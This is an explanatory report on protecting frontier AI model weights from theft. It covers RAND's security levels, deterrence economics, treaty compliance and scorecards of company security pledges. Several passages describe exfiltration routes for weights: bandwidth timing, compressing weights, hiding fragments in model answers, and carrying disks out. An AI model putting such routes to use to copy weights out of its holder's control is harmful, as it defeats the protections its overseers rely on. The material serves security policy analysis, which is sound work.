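# Enforcing promises and rules against the unauthorised copying of frontier AI model weights

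## What copying model weights means, and who has undertaken to prevent it

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A frontier model, one of the most generally capable at the time, has many billions of them. The developer stores the weights as files, and anyone with the files, suitable software and enough chips can run the model. Unauthorised copying means obtaining a usable copy of the weights without the holder's permission, through theft, a leak or breach of contract.

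Since 2023 AI companies have published policies promising to protect their model weights from unauthorised copying, and in 2026 the US government applied its export rules to two named models. Governments had earlier promised one another not to steal trade secrets over computer networks, which presumably include model weights. Whether anyone enforces these undertakings depends partly on the fact that a thief can copy weights while leaving the originals in place.

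### What a thief gets, and what else a thief needs

Two files that hold the same numbers in the same order are the same model, so a copy works as well as the original. The holder may not notice the copying, because their own file still works.

Most later work on the subject builds on *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues for RAND, a US research organisation. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights avoids that expense and the work of gathering data and improving the training methods. According to RAND, the thief still needs computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the layout into which the weights fit. The study put the cost of running the model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The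 architecture contains much less information than the weights, and an engineer can remember it. A thief might also infer it from the structure of the weights.

That list of what a thief needs should perhaps also include staff who can keep the model running and software that spreads it over several chips, because a terabyte of weights does not fit in the memory of one current AI chip. But people who run open-weight models (whose developers publish the weights for download) need the same software, and much of it is free. Neither requirement would delay a state or a large company for long.

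Chips are the more serious limit, though they limit training far more than use. In July 2026, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, leaked remarks showed Liang Wenfeng, the head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, saying he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model. Huawei could supply 16,000. That many chips could still run a great many copies of a model that somebody else had trained. If so, a shortage of chips makes stolen weights more attractive, because they let a developer skip training, the step for which it lacks chips.

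A developer that keeps its weights private can monitor how customers use the model and close their accounts, but it loses that control when a thief runs the model on other hardware. Anyone with the weights can also retrain the model until it stops refusing dangerous requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) therefore compares the risks of stolen weights to those of open-weight models, and adds that the mitigations may all be absent.

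### How long a terabyte takes to leave

Take a model with one trillion weights and store each of them in one byte, which is eight bits. The file is then 10¹² bytes, or one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. (RAND's estimate for frontier models in 2024 was in the terabytes, so the example is realistic.) The time to send it is the number of bits divided by the speed of the connection:

- at 10 gigabits a second, 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10¹⁰ = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes;
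- at 10 megabits a second, 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁷ = 800,000 seconds, or about 9 days.

A large data centre has more than enough connections of the faster kind, but its operator could cap all data leaving the machines that hold the weights at the slower speed. Those machines could still send out 1.25 million bytes a second, or roughly 200,000 English words. Limiting outgoing data is a security measure because the weights are far larger than the model's answers, so a cap can let the answers through while making the weights slow to copy out.

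RAND's interviewees had what the study calls a heated debate about such limits. Some thought them incredibly useful and only a minor inconvenience, while others thought them both ineffective and ruinous to legitimate use. A limit of 200,000 words a second is generous for text, but much less so for video or for researchers who move weights between sites. The nine days needed to copy the weights at that rate help only if someone is watching for the theft, and RAND notes that most advanced intruders stay in a network for years before anyone finds them. A thief can also shorten the wait by storing each weight in fewer bits, though this lowers the model's quality somewhat. Network limits also don't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk.

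Developers do use controls of this kind. In 2025 the Ukrainian outlet Babel, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that OpenAI protects its weights by blocking all internet connections without specific approval. A thief might still hide pieces of the weights inside the model's ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checks on those answers, meant to make a covert theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours.

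### What does not count as unauthorised copying

An open release permits anyone to copy a model's weights. When the Chinese company Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi K3 model, everyone who downloads them gets a full working copy without stealing it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* quotes the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos, who compares such a model to a helper you can take home and use as you like. Once the weights are public, there is no point in guarding any particular copy.

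Distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers, is harder to classify. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes how a smaller model learns to emulate a larger one from pairs of prompts and responses. Senior US officials have called the practice stealing, and RAND's study includes it among 38 ways of attacking a model because the study covers mimicry as well as theft. But the distiller ends up with a different file, which reproduces some of the original's ability, and gets the training material from the developer's servers as ordinary answers. Secure storage and a cap on outgoing data do little to prevent this, so a developer's failure to stop distillation doesn't show that its weights are badly guarded.

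Unauthorised use of a model is different from copying its weights. In April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the AI developer Anthropic learned that a few contractors at outside firms had obtained a key to its systems and were using its models beyond their assigned work. One of these models was Mythos Preview, then among its most capable. Anthropic contained that access within 90 minutes of learning of it. Nobody had taken weights. If they had, Anthropic could not have stopped them from using the copy by cancelling a key.

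### Three duties

The undertakings that bear on copying fall into three duties, and different parties owe them.

Whoever holds the weights has the duty to guard them. Anthropic accepted this duty in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a public document that ties security measures to how dangerous a model might be. In the text quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the company undertakes to evaluate whether its measures make it "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers in scope include criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, the company's own employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. States that build a new attack specifically for this target are out of scope. It is unclear to whom Anthropic owes this duty, since no counterparty signed the policy and the company judges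 its own compliance.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers that have published such a policy. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all cover the security of weights (METR, 2025). Other developers have made no public security commitment, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In the European Union, the AI Act backs these promises with law. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act calls for extensive cybersecurity measures from providers of general-purpose models, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026).

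The duty not to take falls on everyone else. People and companies owe it under ordinary criminal law on computer intrusion and trade secrets. Between states there is less to point to. In September 2015 the United States and China each undertook not to conduct or knowingly support the theft of intellectual property over computer networks for commercial advantage. That was a political understanding, older than any of the models at issue, and a theft for military purposes would fall outside its wording. People who work on AI security do not seem to lean on promises of this sort. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, drew on more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society to rank what the field should do. A national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets came first in importance. (Several of the authors work for firms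 that sell AI security, as the paper discloses.)

Here too the holder has a duty not to export, but owes it to its own government. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, which tells a named company that it needs an export licence for a stated item. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic then needed a licence before any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered release to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. The department withdrew it on 30 June, after the models had been offline for 18 days, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The requirement had little to do with copying. Tech Policy Press's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*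 points out that the weights of such models stay in the United States, and customers abroad use the models through cloud services.

One event can breach one of these duties without breaching the others. If a foreign intelligence service spends a year breaking into a careful developer's systems and copies its weights, the service has breached the duty not to take them. The developer may still have kept its promise to guard the weights, because that promise did not cover such an attacker, and it has not exported anything in any ordinary sense. If the developer instead publishes the weights itself, nobody has taken them, but publishing them could be an offence where a licence is required.

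### RAND's five levels, and where developers stand

A duty to guard model weights needs a standard for how much security is enough. The usual standard is the scale of security levels, SL1 to SL5, from RAND's 2024 study. The scale defines each level by the strongest attacker that the system can probably stop.

| Level | Attackers | Some of the measures it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs; untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs |
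| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate-effort attacks | Weights on servers only, never on local devices; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through software that resists copying; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Limits on outgoing data, enforced in hardware; four layers |
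| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network; eight layers |

RAND built the scale from interviews with about thirty experts, who agreed on the lower levels but much less on the upper ones. Their views ranged from thinking the SL3 measures sufficient against everybody to thinking that no system could ever seriously hinder a top state's best effort. RAND also said that its lists of measures were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so in 2024 a claim to be "at SL3" was partly a matter of opinion.

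RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls against 31 kinds of attack, and estimates that a developer could put them in place within six to 12 months. The 2024 study called SL5 "currently not possible", but RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) says developers can build SL5 facilities today with proven technology, including links that carry data in one direction only. Those facilities would run finished models and would not cover the laboratories where researchers train and modify them.

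Developers are well below that. RAND (2024) listed seven measures that they should adopt first and said that none was in wide use at the time. A later commentary, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, reports that Google DeepMind said it had implemented SL2 and that OpenAI did not say which attackers it could withstand.

The most recent public judgement comes from the *Financial Times*, which reported that security reviews put both Anthropic and OpenAI at or below SL3. The evidence for the rating is thin, because it comes from two people familiar with the matter and Reuters could not verify it, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied the companies' practices, said on the record that the two "are not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Gupta, *OpenAI and Anthropic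 systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*). Anthropic had conceded in an August risk report that its protections were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against state hackers using advanced methods. It did not believe that any leading developer had reached the level required.

The attackers that define SL3 are close to those in Anthropic's own pledge, so if Rosen is right, the company may fall short of what it promised as well as of what critics would like. It could still be keeping its promise, since a developer could hold off most such attackers without meeting every control on RAND's list, but an outsider has no way to tell.

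### What enforcement would consist of

Enforcing any of the three duties takes several steps, and a failure at an early one usually stops the rest.

An obligation must first be clear enough for people to tell when it has been breached. A list of 262 controls is clear enough, but "highly protected against most attackers" probably isn't. The next requirement is verification, the checks by which an outsider establishes whether a party is keeping its obligation. An auditor can inspect a developer's locks, logs and staff lists, so the duty to guard weights can in principle be verified, even if the public currently relies on anonymous sources. The duty not to take weights gives an auditor nothing comparable to inspect, because a government cannot show that it lacks a file.

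Copying leaves the original weights in place, so to detect a breach the holder has to catch the transfer in its records or recognise its model in someone else's hands. Research on fingerprinting models is meant to help with the latter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, which is consistent with either no theft or undetected theft. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public.

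The next step after detection is attribution, which means establishing who did it with enough confidence to act. No one can impose a penalty, such as a prosecution, a fine or sanctions, until that is done, and then only on a culprit within reach. A government can reach a negligent developer in its own country, but mostly can't reach a foreign intelligence service.

The last step is repairing the harm, which may be impossible when weights are stolen. Unlike someone who returns a stolen painting, a thief who returns a file may still have copies, and a court that orders them deleted cannot confirm that they were. The commercial harm shrinks as better models appear and the stolen one loses its edge. The risk of misuse falls less, since a model that could help someone build a weapon when it was stolen can still do so years later.

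## What theory predicts about deterring the copying of a file

A government can punish a thief of model weights only if it first detects the theft and identifies the thief. The probability of punishment is the product of the probabilities of these three steps, so it is low if any one of them is low. The economics of crime offers a way to estimate how large the penalty must then be to deter the thief.

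### How large a penalty would have to be

The standard model is that of the economist Gary Becker. In an essay that first appeared in 1968, Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. Write Y for the gain from the offence, f for the penalty (in money), p for the probability of conviction and U for utility, the economist's measure of how much someone values an outcome. The expected utility of the offence is then

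p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y).

An offender who is neutral about risk cares only about the average outcome, which is Y − p × f, where Y is the gain, p is the probability of conviction and f is the penalty. If the alternative is worth nothing, the penalty deters that offender when it is larger than the gain divided by the probability of conviction (f > Y / p).

Becker's p is the share of offences that end in conviction. For model weights, it helps to split p into the probabilities of detection, attribution and punishment. The probabilities in this table are invented, because nobody knows the real ones.

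| | Physical good | File |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of detection | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Probability of attribution, given detection | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of punishment, given attribution | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Product | 0.15 | 0.0125 |
| Penalty needed to deter | more than about 7 times the gain | more than 80 times the gain |

The columns differ only in the chance of detection. The owner of a stolen machine will probably notice that it is gone, but copying a file leaves the original in place, so its owner may not notice. The lower chance of detection makes the necessary penalty twelve times as large for the file. If the gain were the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train, the penalty would have to exceed $520 million for the physical good and $6.2 billion for the file.

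The multiple of 80 depends on the guess that holders detect 5% of copying. If they detected half, the multiple would fall to 8, whereas perfect attribution or certain punishment would each only halve it to 40. Extra effort would therefore help most if spent on detection, but only against culprits within reach. If an intelligence officer never leaves a country that will not extradite them, the probability of personal punishment is close to zero, and better detection does not change that.

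In theory, a government can make up for a low chance of conviction with a larger penalty, because half the probability and twice the penalty deter a risk-neutral offender equally well. Catching people is expensive, so the cheapest policy would be to catch very few offenders and punish them extremely harshly. Becker derives this result but notes that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is so severe. A government with good evidence against a nuclear-armed trading partner will probably also hesitate to impose a penalty worth 80 times the theft, so the probability of punishment falls as the penalty rises.

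Becker also cites studies of seven serious crimes in the United States, in which offenders usually responded more to the probability of conviction than to the severity of the sentence. In his model, this means that these offenders like taking risks. If people who steal weights are similar, a rare but severe penalty would deter them less than the table suggests. It is hard to say whether a state's intelligence service has a similar attitude to risk.

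### Why holders spend too little on protection

Security can discourage even thieves whom nobody can punish, because it makes them less likely to succeed. If better protection lowers a thief's chance of success from one in ten to one in a hundred, the expected gain falls by nine tenths. The developer has to provide most of that protection, and it decides how much to spend based on its own losses.

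The economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb built a widely used model of how much a company should spend on protecting its information. A company faces a probability v of a breach and a loss L if one happens, so its expected loss is v × L. It should keep adding protection as long as another dollar spent reduces the expected loss by more than a dollar. Later dollars usually reduce the risk less than early ones, so it stops well before it has spent the whole expected loss. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (Gordon, Loeb and Zhou, 2016) restates the main result that, for two broad classes of functions linking spending to the chance of a breach, the best amount never exceeds roughly 37% of the expected loss (v × L ÷ e, where e is about 2.718). Mathematicians have since extended the rule to many more functions, and others have found cases where it fails.

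L is the company's own loss, and a theft of weights can also harm people outside the company. Suppose a developer has a 10% chance of losing its weights and would lose $1 billion if that happened. Suppose also that spending z million dollars on security divides the chance by 1 + z/10, so that the first $10 million halves it. (These figures are invented too.) The developer's total expected cost, in millions of dollars, is

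100 ÷ (1 + z/10) + z.

The developer's expected total cost is lowest when z is about 22, meaning it spends about $22 million, which leaves a 3.2% chance of theft. Suppose the theft would also do $9 billion of harm to other people. The 100 in the formula becomes 1,000, the best value of z rises to 90, and the remaining chance of theft falls to 1%. Spending $22 million is still best for the developer, but spending about four times as much would be best once the harm to others is counted. Economists call such losses externalities, and *Investing in Cybersecurity* gives a version of the model that includes them.

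The size of the gap for real developers is uncertain. A company whose whole business depends on one model has a strong reason to guard it, but its customers may never hear about a theft, and the victims of any misuse are mostly strangers. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, examined seven American systems of security rules in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The bodies that set up these systems believed that market forces alone gave too little protection, and used rewards and penalties to change how much companies found worth spending. Their belief is consistent with the theory, but it is not a measurement of underspending.

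Becker's condition applies to a negligent developer as well as to a thief. In the invented example, raising security spending from $22 million to $90 million costs the developer about $47 million, after subtracting the reduction in its own expected loss. Attribution is certain, because everyone knows whose data centre it is. If an auditor would notice the shortfall with probability 0.9 and a regulator would then impose a fine with probability 0.8, the overall probability of a fine is 0.72. A fine of more than about $65 million would therefore be enough to deter the shortfall, compared with the $6.2 billion penalty needed for the thief in the earlier example.

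This is the main theoretical reason to enforce the duty to guard weights ahead of the duty not to take them. It holds only if the regulator fines developers for missing controls. A fine for losing the weights would depend on someone detecting the theft, so the 5% would apply again, and it would give developers a reason not to look for thefts. Even a well-designed fine can't make a developer withstand an attacker whom nobody knows how to stop. Mitch and colleagues also warn that overly strict requirements could limit innovation and keep small firms out.

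### Copies that nobody can recall

In Becker's model, thieves of files are hard to deter almost entirely because the chance of detection is low. The impossibility of recalling a stolen file makes little difference. In his formula, the offender keeps the gain even after conviction. If conviction also took the gain away, as when the police recover a stolen painting, the risk-neutral thief's expected return would be (1 − p) × Y − p × f. The necessary penalty would then be smaller by exactly the amount of the gain, or 79 times the gain instead of 80 for the file in the table.

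Whether a copy can be recalled matters more once someone has discovered the breach. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) describes a large radar that the Soviet Union built near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, in breach of its 1972 treaty with the United States on missile defences. The United States raised the matter for years and made progress on later arms agreements depend on resolving it. The Soviet government eventually admitted the breach and agreed to eliminate the radar. The United States had a definite demand, and satellites could presumably show whether the Soviets had met it. A government that has copied weights can promise to delete them, but nobody can check that it has. Its accuser therefore has no obvious point at which to lift sanctions, and the thief gains little by giving in.

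According to Chayes and Chayes, officials in the Carter administration wanted checks on arms treaties to reveal any significant attempt at evasion in time to respond effectively. That standard was practical for a radar, which takes years to build, but it is much less practical for model weights, because a fast connection can transfer a terabyte of them in 13 minutes.

### Retaliation after a late discovery

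No court can fine a foreign government as it can fine a company, so treaties rely largely on retaliation. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, analyse this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. In their example, two states start with tariffs of 100% and agree to lower them. If one cheats, the other goes back to high tariffs for a set number of periods. To deter cheating, the punishment must cause a loss at least as large as the gain from cheating, but it need not take the same form as the offence.

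As a treaty's tariff cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits. A 5% cut requires a threat of two periods of punishment, and even a threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

Tariffs are easy to see because importers have to pay them at customs, but a breach that is discovered late takes a larger penalty to deter. Downs and colleagues assume that a benefit one period from now is worth 95% of the same benefit today. On that assumption, if the victim spots a breach after one period, a penalty of 1.05 times the cheat's gain from that period cancels it. If discovery takes ten periods, the cheat has collected about 8 times one period's gain in today's terms, and a penalty that far away counts for only 60% of its size, so it has to be about 13 times one period's gain. If the benefit continues for ever after discovery, as it could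 with a copied file that nobody can take back, the penalty has to be about 33 times one period's gain. These figures assume that the victim eventually finds out.

Retaliation in kind wouldn't work well either. The United States could respond to a Chinese theft by copying Chinese weights, but developers such as Moonshot already publish theirs. Downs and colleagues note that states can retaliate for a breach in other areas, such as trade. This is more promising here, although it also harms the state that retaliates.

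A state may also keep its promises to protect its reputation. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a treaty capping the computing power used to train models. He argues that if the parties cannot physically stop one another's AI development, a great power would comply mainly to avoid damaging its reputation. A ban on copying weights would rely on reputation in much the same way, except that the reputation of a state that copies secretly does not suffer until someone can make a convincing accusation.

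### The falling value of stolen weights

The calculations so far may overstate what a thief gains. In Becker's model, people compare an offence with their best alternative, and someone who wants a capable AI model can instead build one or download an open-weight model for free.

Finke, citing a 2026 estimate by Emberson, puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If that is right, a Chinese developer that steals the best American model gains about seven months, which is probably worth much less than the full cost of training the model. The estimate compares countries and does not directly measure how far open-weight models trail. But several Chinese developers publish their weights, so other would-be thieves may not have to wait much longer than seven months for a comparable model.

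If the advantage shrinks evenly to zero over the seven months, the thief receives about half of the total benefit in the first two months and 82% in the first four. A holder who discovers the theft after a year has little commercial advantage left to protect, and the remaining reason to punish the thief is to discourage the next theft.

A thief who wants to keep up with the frontier needs a new copy every few months, so one theft may well be followed by another. If each theft has an independent 5% chance of being detected, the holders have about a 40% chance of detecting at least one of ten thefts. States that expect to deal with each other repeatedly can also threaten consequences in later dealings. The short life of a model therefore restores some of the deterrence that is lost when thefts are discovered late.

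How reassuring this is depends on the thief. An intelligence service could gain a great deal from seven months with an unusually good hacking tool. A developer that lacks the chips to train a frontier model might use the stolen one as a starting point and keep some of the advantage for years. Distillation and any undetected thefts may also have narrowed the gap, in which case it understates what a rival gains by copying.

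A stolen copy adds little to the danger of misuse once anyone can download a model with the same abilities. That may take a long time for the most dangerous abilities if developers decide not to publish models that have them.

### Two explanations of why states keep treaties

Political scientists and lawyers disagree about how much compliance depends on punishment. Chayes and Chayes argue that states generally tend to keep their promises. Reassessing whether a treaty is still worth following takes time and money, so officials usually follow the rule, and anyone who proposes to break it has to make a strong case. States also negotiate treaties to suit their interests, and their leaders feel some obligation to obey them. Chayes and Chayes admit that no one can confirm this tendency statistically, but they adopt it as a working assumption because they find it more useful for improving compliance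 than the opposite assumption.

In their view, states seldom decide to cheat. More often they fail to comply because the treaty is ambiguous, the government lacks the means to do what it promised, or the necessary changes take time. They distinguish between promises about a state's own conduct and promises to control private parties. Any state, however poor, can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but to cut sulphur dioxide emissions it has to regulate power stations and drivers, which even rich countries find difficult.

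A ban on copying weights could include both kinds of promise. A government can refrain from ordering its own spies to copy them, so it couldn't blame incapacity if it broke that promise. Stopping private hackers and companies is harder. Ambiguous terms would also cause disputes, such as whether a ban on theft for commercial advantage covers a model that is useful to both businesses and armies. Chayes and Chayes's theory predicts that governments would mostly obey a clearly worded ban on their own conduct. Breaches would come mainly from people whom governments fail to control and from disputes over terms, such as whether distillation counts as copying. The remedies would be better definitions, help for governments with weak police and regulators, and more openness.

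They argue that a treaty can survive a fair number of breaches, as speed limits do on American highways, where the average driver goes perhaps ten miles an hour too fast and few people mind. They expect less tolerance in matters of national security. Their view is harder to apply to weights, because a state that breaks a ban on copying just once has an entire model, while exceeding a missile limit by 1% gives it only 1% more missiles.

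Downs and colleagues accept that states generally comply with treaties, but they dispute what this shows. States choose which treaties to sign and tend to avoid those they expect to break, so a good record may mean only that they chose easy ones. Downs and colleagues therefore consider a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties need more punishment to deter violations.

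Their examples are fairly persuasive. SALT II, a 1979 arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. According to research they cite, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer required cuts that polluters were already willing to make. When governments agreed on more demanding trade rules in the 1990s, they also made retaliation against violators more automatic.

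Some later arms treaties made deep cuts in weapons without providing for enforcement. Downs and colleagues concede this, but reply that the Soviet system was collapsing, so it is unclear how many weapons it would have built without the treaties. Their reply is reasonable, but it also lets them discount the best evidence against their argument.

The theory predicts that states would respond differently to a ban on copying weights. A state whose own companies have the best models gives up little by promising not to steal, and would probably comply without any threat. A state that is behind and short of chips gives up much more. It would need to fear a heavy punishment to comply, and that threat is hard to make when the chance of detection is low. Such a state might refuse to sign, insist on wording that doesn't cover the thefts it wants to commit, or sign and cheat.

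Cheating of that kind has happened with objects much larger than a file. After the First World War, the great powers negotiated a treaty in Washington to limit their warships. Downs and colleagues report that the Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20% over its announced size, and that two American aircraft carriers exceeded the treaty's limit of 33,000 tons by almost 3,000. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, according to a study by Robert Kaufman that they cite, and domestic politics hindered a response to those that officials knew about or suspected.

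Downs and colleagues probably have the better explanation for theft by intelligence services. These services are capable and act deliberately, so incapacity and confusion about the rules explain little of what they do. Chayes and Chayes seem more useful for understanding a government's promise to control companies and criminals, which it may fail to keep even if it is sincere. Both theories are hard to test on model weights because no theft had been confirmed by the end of 2025.

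## Scorecards of voluntary pledges

In the United States, companies' duty to guard model weights has largely rested on voluntary promises. The best-studied promises date from July 2023, when seven AI companies made eight commitments to the Biden White House on safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. The government set no penalty for breaking the commitments and created no system to monitor compliance. The companies' record therefore gives some idea of what they do, or at least publicly say they do, when nobody compels them.

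One of the eight commitments concerned model weights. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, link it to warnings from senior US officials that China and other adversaries might try to steal leading companies' models. The signatories also promised to release weights "only when intended", but the text gave no guidance on how a company should decide, so a company that deliberately published its weights did not break its promise.

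The White House changed the scope of the pledge within two months. The July version covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which at the time meant models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. Read literally, it placed no obligation on a company that never overtook those models. The September version covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best one. This made the promise meaningful for companies such as Adobe and Salesforce, which were not competing to build the most capable model, but it also meant that very different businesses had signed nearly the same text.

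### Thirty yes-or-no questions

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to all 16 signatories. They used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analyses. Two of the researchers independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (76%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. For indicators that concerned a particular model, the team assessed the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1 or Meta's Llama 3.3.

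Three of the indicators concern weights.

| Indicator | What a company had to show | Companies that earned the point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cybersecurity practices for weights | Controls that protect the weights in particular, beyond good general security | Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Insider-threat detection | A programme for detecting insider threats to its models or AI services | Anthropic |
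| Access limited to relevant staff | Only staff who need the weights for their jobs can reach them | Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |

The 16 companies earned eight of the 48 points available on the three indicators about weights, or 17%. The average over all 30 indicators was 53% (52% in the abstract of the version that Wang and colleagues published in conference proceedings). OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft earned two points each, and Amazon and Google earned one each. The other 11 companies scored zero: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI.

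The same paper gives 17% in its abstract and 23% in its results section because the two figures treat Palantir differently. In their detailed tables, the researchers gave Palantir all three points by default because, as far as they knew, it did not develop frontier models. The abstract's figure counts it as zero. Leaving Palantir out gives 8 points out of 45, or 18%, so it makes little difference whether Palantir is excluded or scored as zero.

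Default points also raised the overall average. Eight companies whose flagship models produce neither sound nor images automatically received all four points for the commitment on labelling such AI-generated content. Excluding those 32 automatic scores, the overall average would be about 50%. The average for security of weights is still far below that, and is the lowest of any commitment. The next lowest, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, was 34%.

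### How firm the eight points are

Companies often earned a point for a sentence or two in their own documents. OpenAI described secure research environments and an internal service, AccessManager, that controls who can reach sensitive resources, including weights. Anthropic described two-party controls, which prevent one person from completing a sensitive action alone, and its Responsible Scaling Policy mentioned an insider-risk programme. Microsoft described security controls for its models and said it logs access requests.

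Small differences in wording decided some of the scores. Cohere wrote that only authorised employees who need them can use its cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools. It got no point for limiting access to weights, because cloud infrastructure is not the same as weights. The scorers gave Google the point for controls that limit access to personnel who need it for business purposes, though their summary of those controls doesn't mention weights either. Inflection missed the point because the restrictions it described covered data and code rather than weights, and Anthropic missed it because its policy described tools for managing access without tying them to weights.

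Both the strict and generous readings are defensible. The average would have been 15% if Google had lost its point for access, and 23% if Cohere, Inflection and Anthropic had each gained one. Neither change would alter the general picture, but a one-point difference between two companies means very little.

Meta scored zero for a different reason. According to Wang and colleagues, it said that it intended to detect insider threats but gave no evidence that it had started, and it described no security practices for the weights of its Llama models. For the access indicator, their appendix only repeats the sentence about insider threats, so the reason for that zero is unclear. But the commitment covers "proprietary and unreleased" weights, and Meta published the weights of Llama 3.3 for anyone to download, so for Meta the commitment applied mainly to models still in training or held back from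 release.

### Which companies did better

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum earned all eight points on weights, out of their possible 18. The Forum is an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 and that Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The ten other signatories earned none of their 30 possible points, apart from Palantir's default. Five of the six members scored, and if five companies had been picked at random from the sixteen, the probability that all five would be Forum members would be 1 in 728.

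Forum members averaged 74% across all 30 indicators, and the other companies averaged 41%. Some of that gap comes from the scoring method, because companies could earn two information-sharing points just by belonging to the Forum. Those two points are worth about 7 percentage points, so most of the gap remains unexplained.

Early signatories also did better. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69% overall, against 45% for those that signed in September. On weights, the July group earned 8 of 21 points, while all later signatories together earned none of 27. The researchers thought it more likely that the July group's business practices already fitted the commitments than that the group had benefited from extra time to publish documents, since both groups had more than 15 months.

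It is hard to learn much from comparing the two correlates, signing in July and belonging to the Forum, because they apply to almost the same companies. Inflection is the only one of the seven July signatories outside the Forum, and it scored 37% overall and zero on weights. This is some evidence, though from only one company, that signing early does nothing by itself.

A company's line of business explains the pattern at least as well. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon all sold access to large general-purpose models whose weights they kept private, so theft would have cost them a great deal. All four earned at least one point. Microsoft openly released its own flagship in the study, the small model Phi-4, but it also offers OpenAI's models through its cloud service and so has private weights to protect. Meta was an early signatory and a Forum member, but it published its flagship's weights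 and scored zero. Nvidia, IBM and Stability AI also published the weights of the models the researchers judged them on, and Scale AI and Palantir mainly sell other things.

This explanation also has exceptions. Adobe kept the weights of its image generator, Firefly, private and still scored zero, as did Inflection. Keeping weights private is probably not enough to earn a score, since the companies that scored above zero also had models, or a partner's models, near the frontier. Those five companies are too few to separate the influence of the Forum from the value of what its members own.

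If line of business is the real cause, the pledge may have changed little. Companies with valuable weights would protect them anyway, for the reasons in Gordon and Loeb's model of security spending, and would have something to report when asked. Downs and colleagues raise the same doubt about good compliance records under treaties. The scorecard cannot show whether the pledge made a difference, because it covers only signatories, and only once, after they had signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges require companies to report what they changed because of the pledge.

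### What a zero means

A company that scored zero may still protect its weights, because a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public statement. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and it covered what models can and cannot do. The researchers also acknowledge that a company could weaken its defences by describing them in full.

How much to infer from silence depends on how often a well-protected company would speak up. Suppose that 70% of companies have an insider-threat programme, that 40% of those mention it in public, and that no company without one claims to have it. (These figures are invented.) The chance that a silent company has a programme is then

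0.7 × 0.6 ÷ (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3) = 58%.

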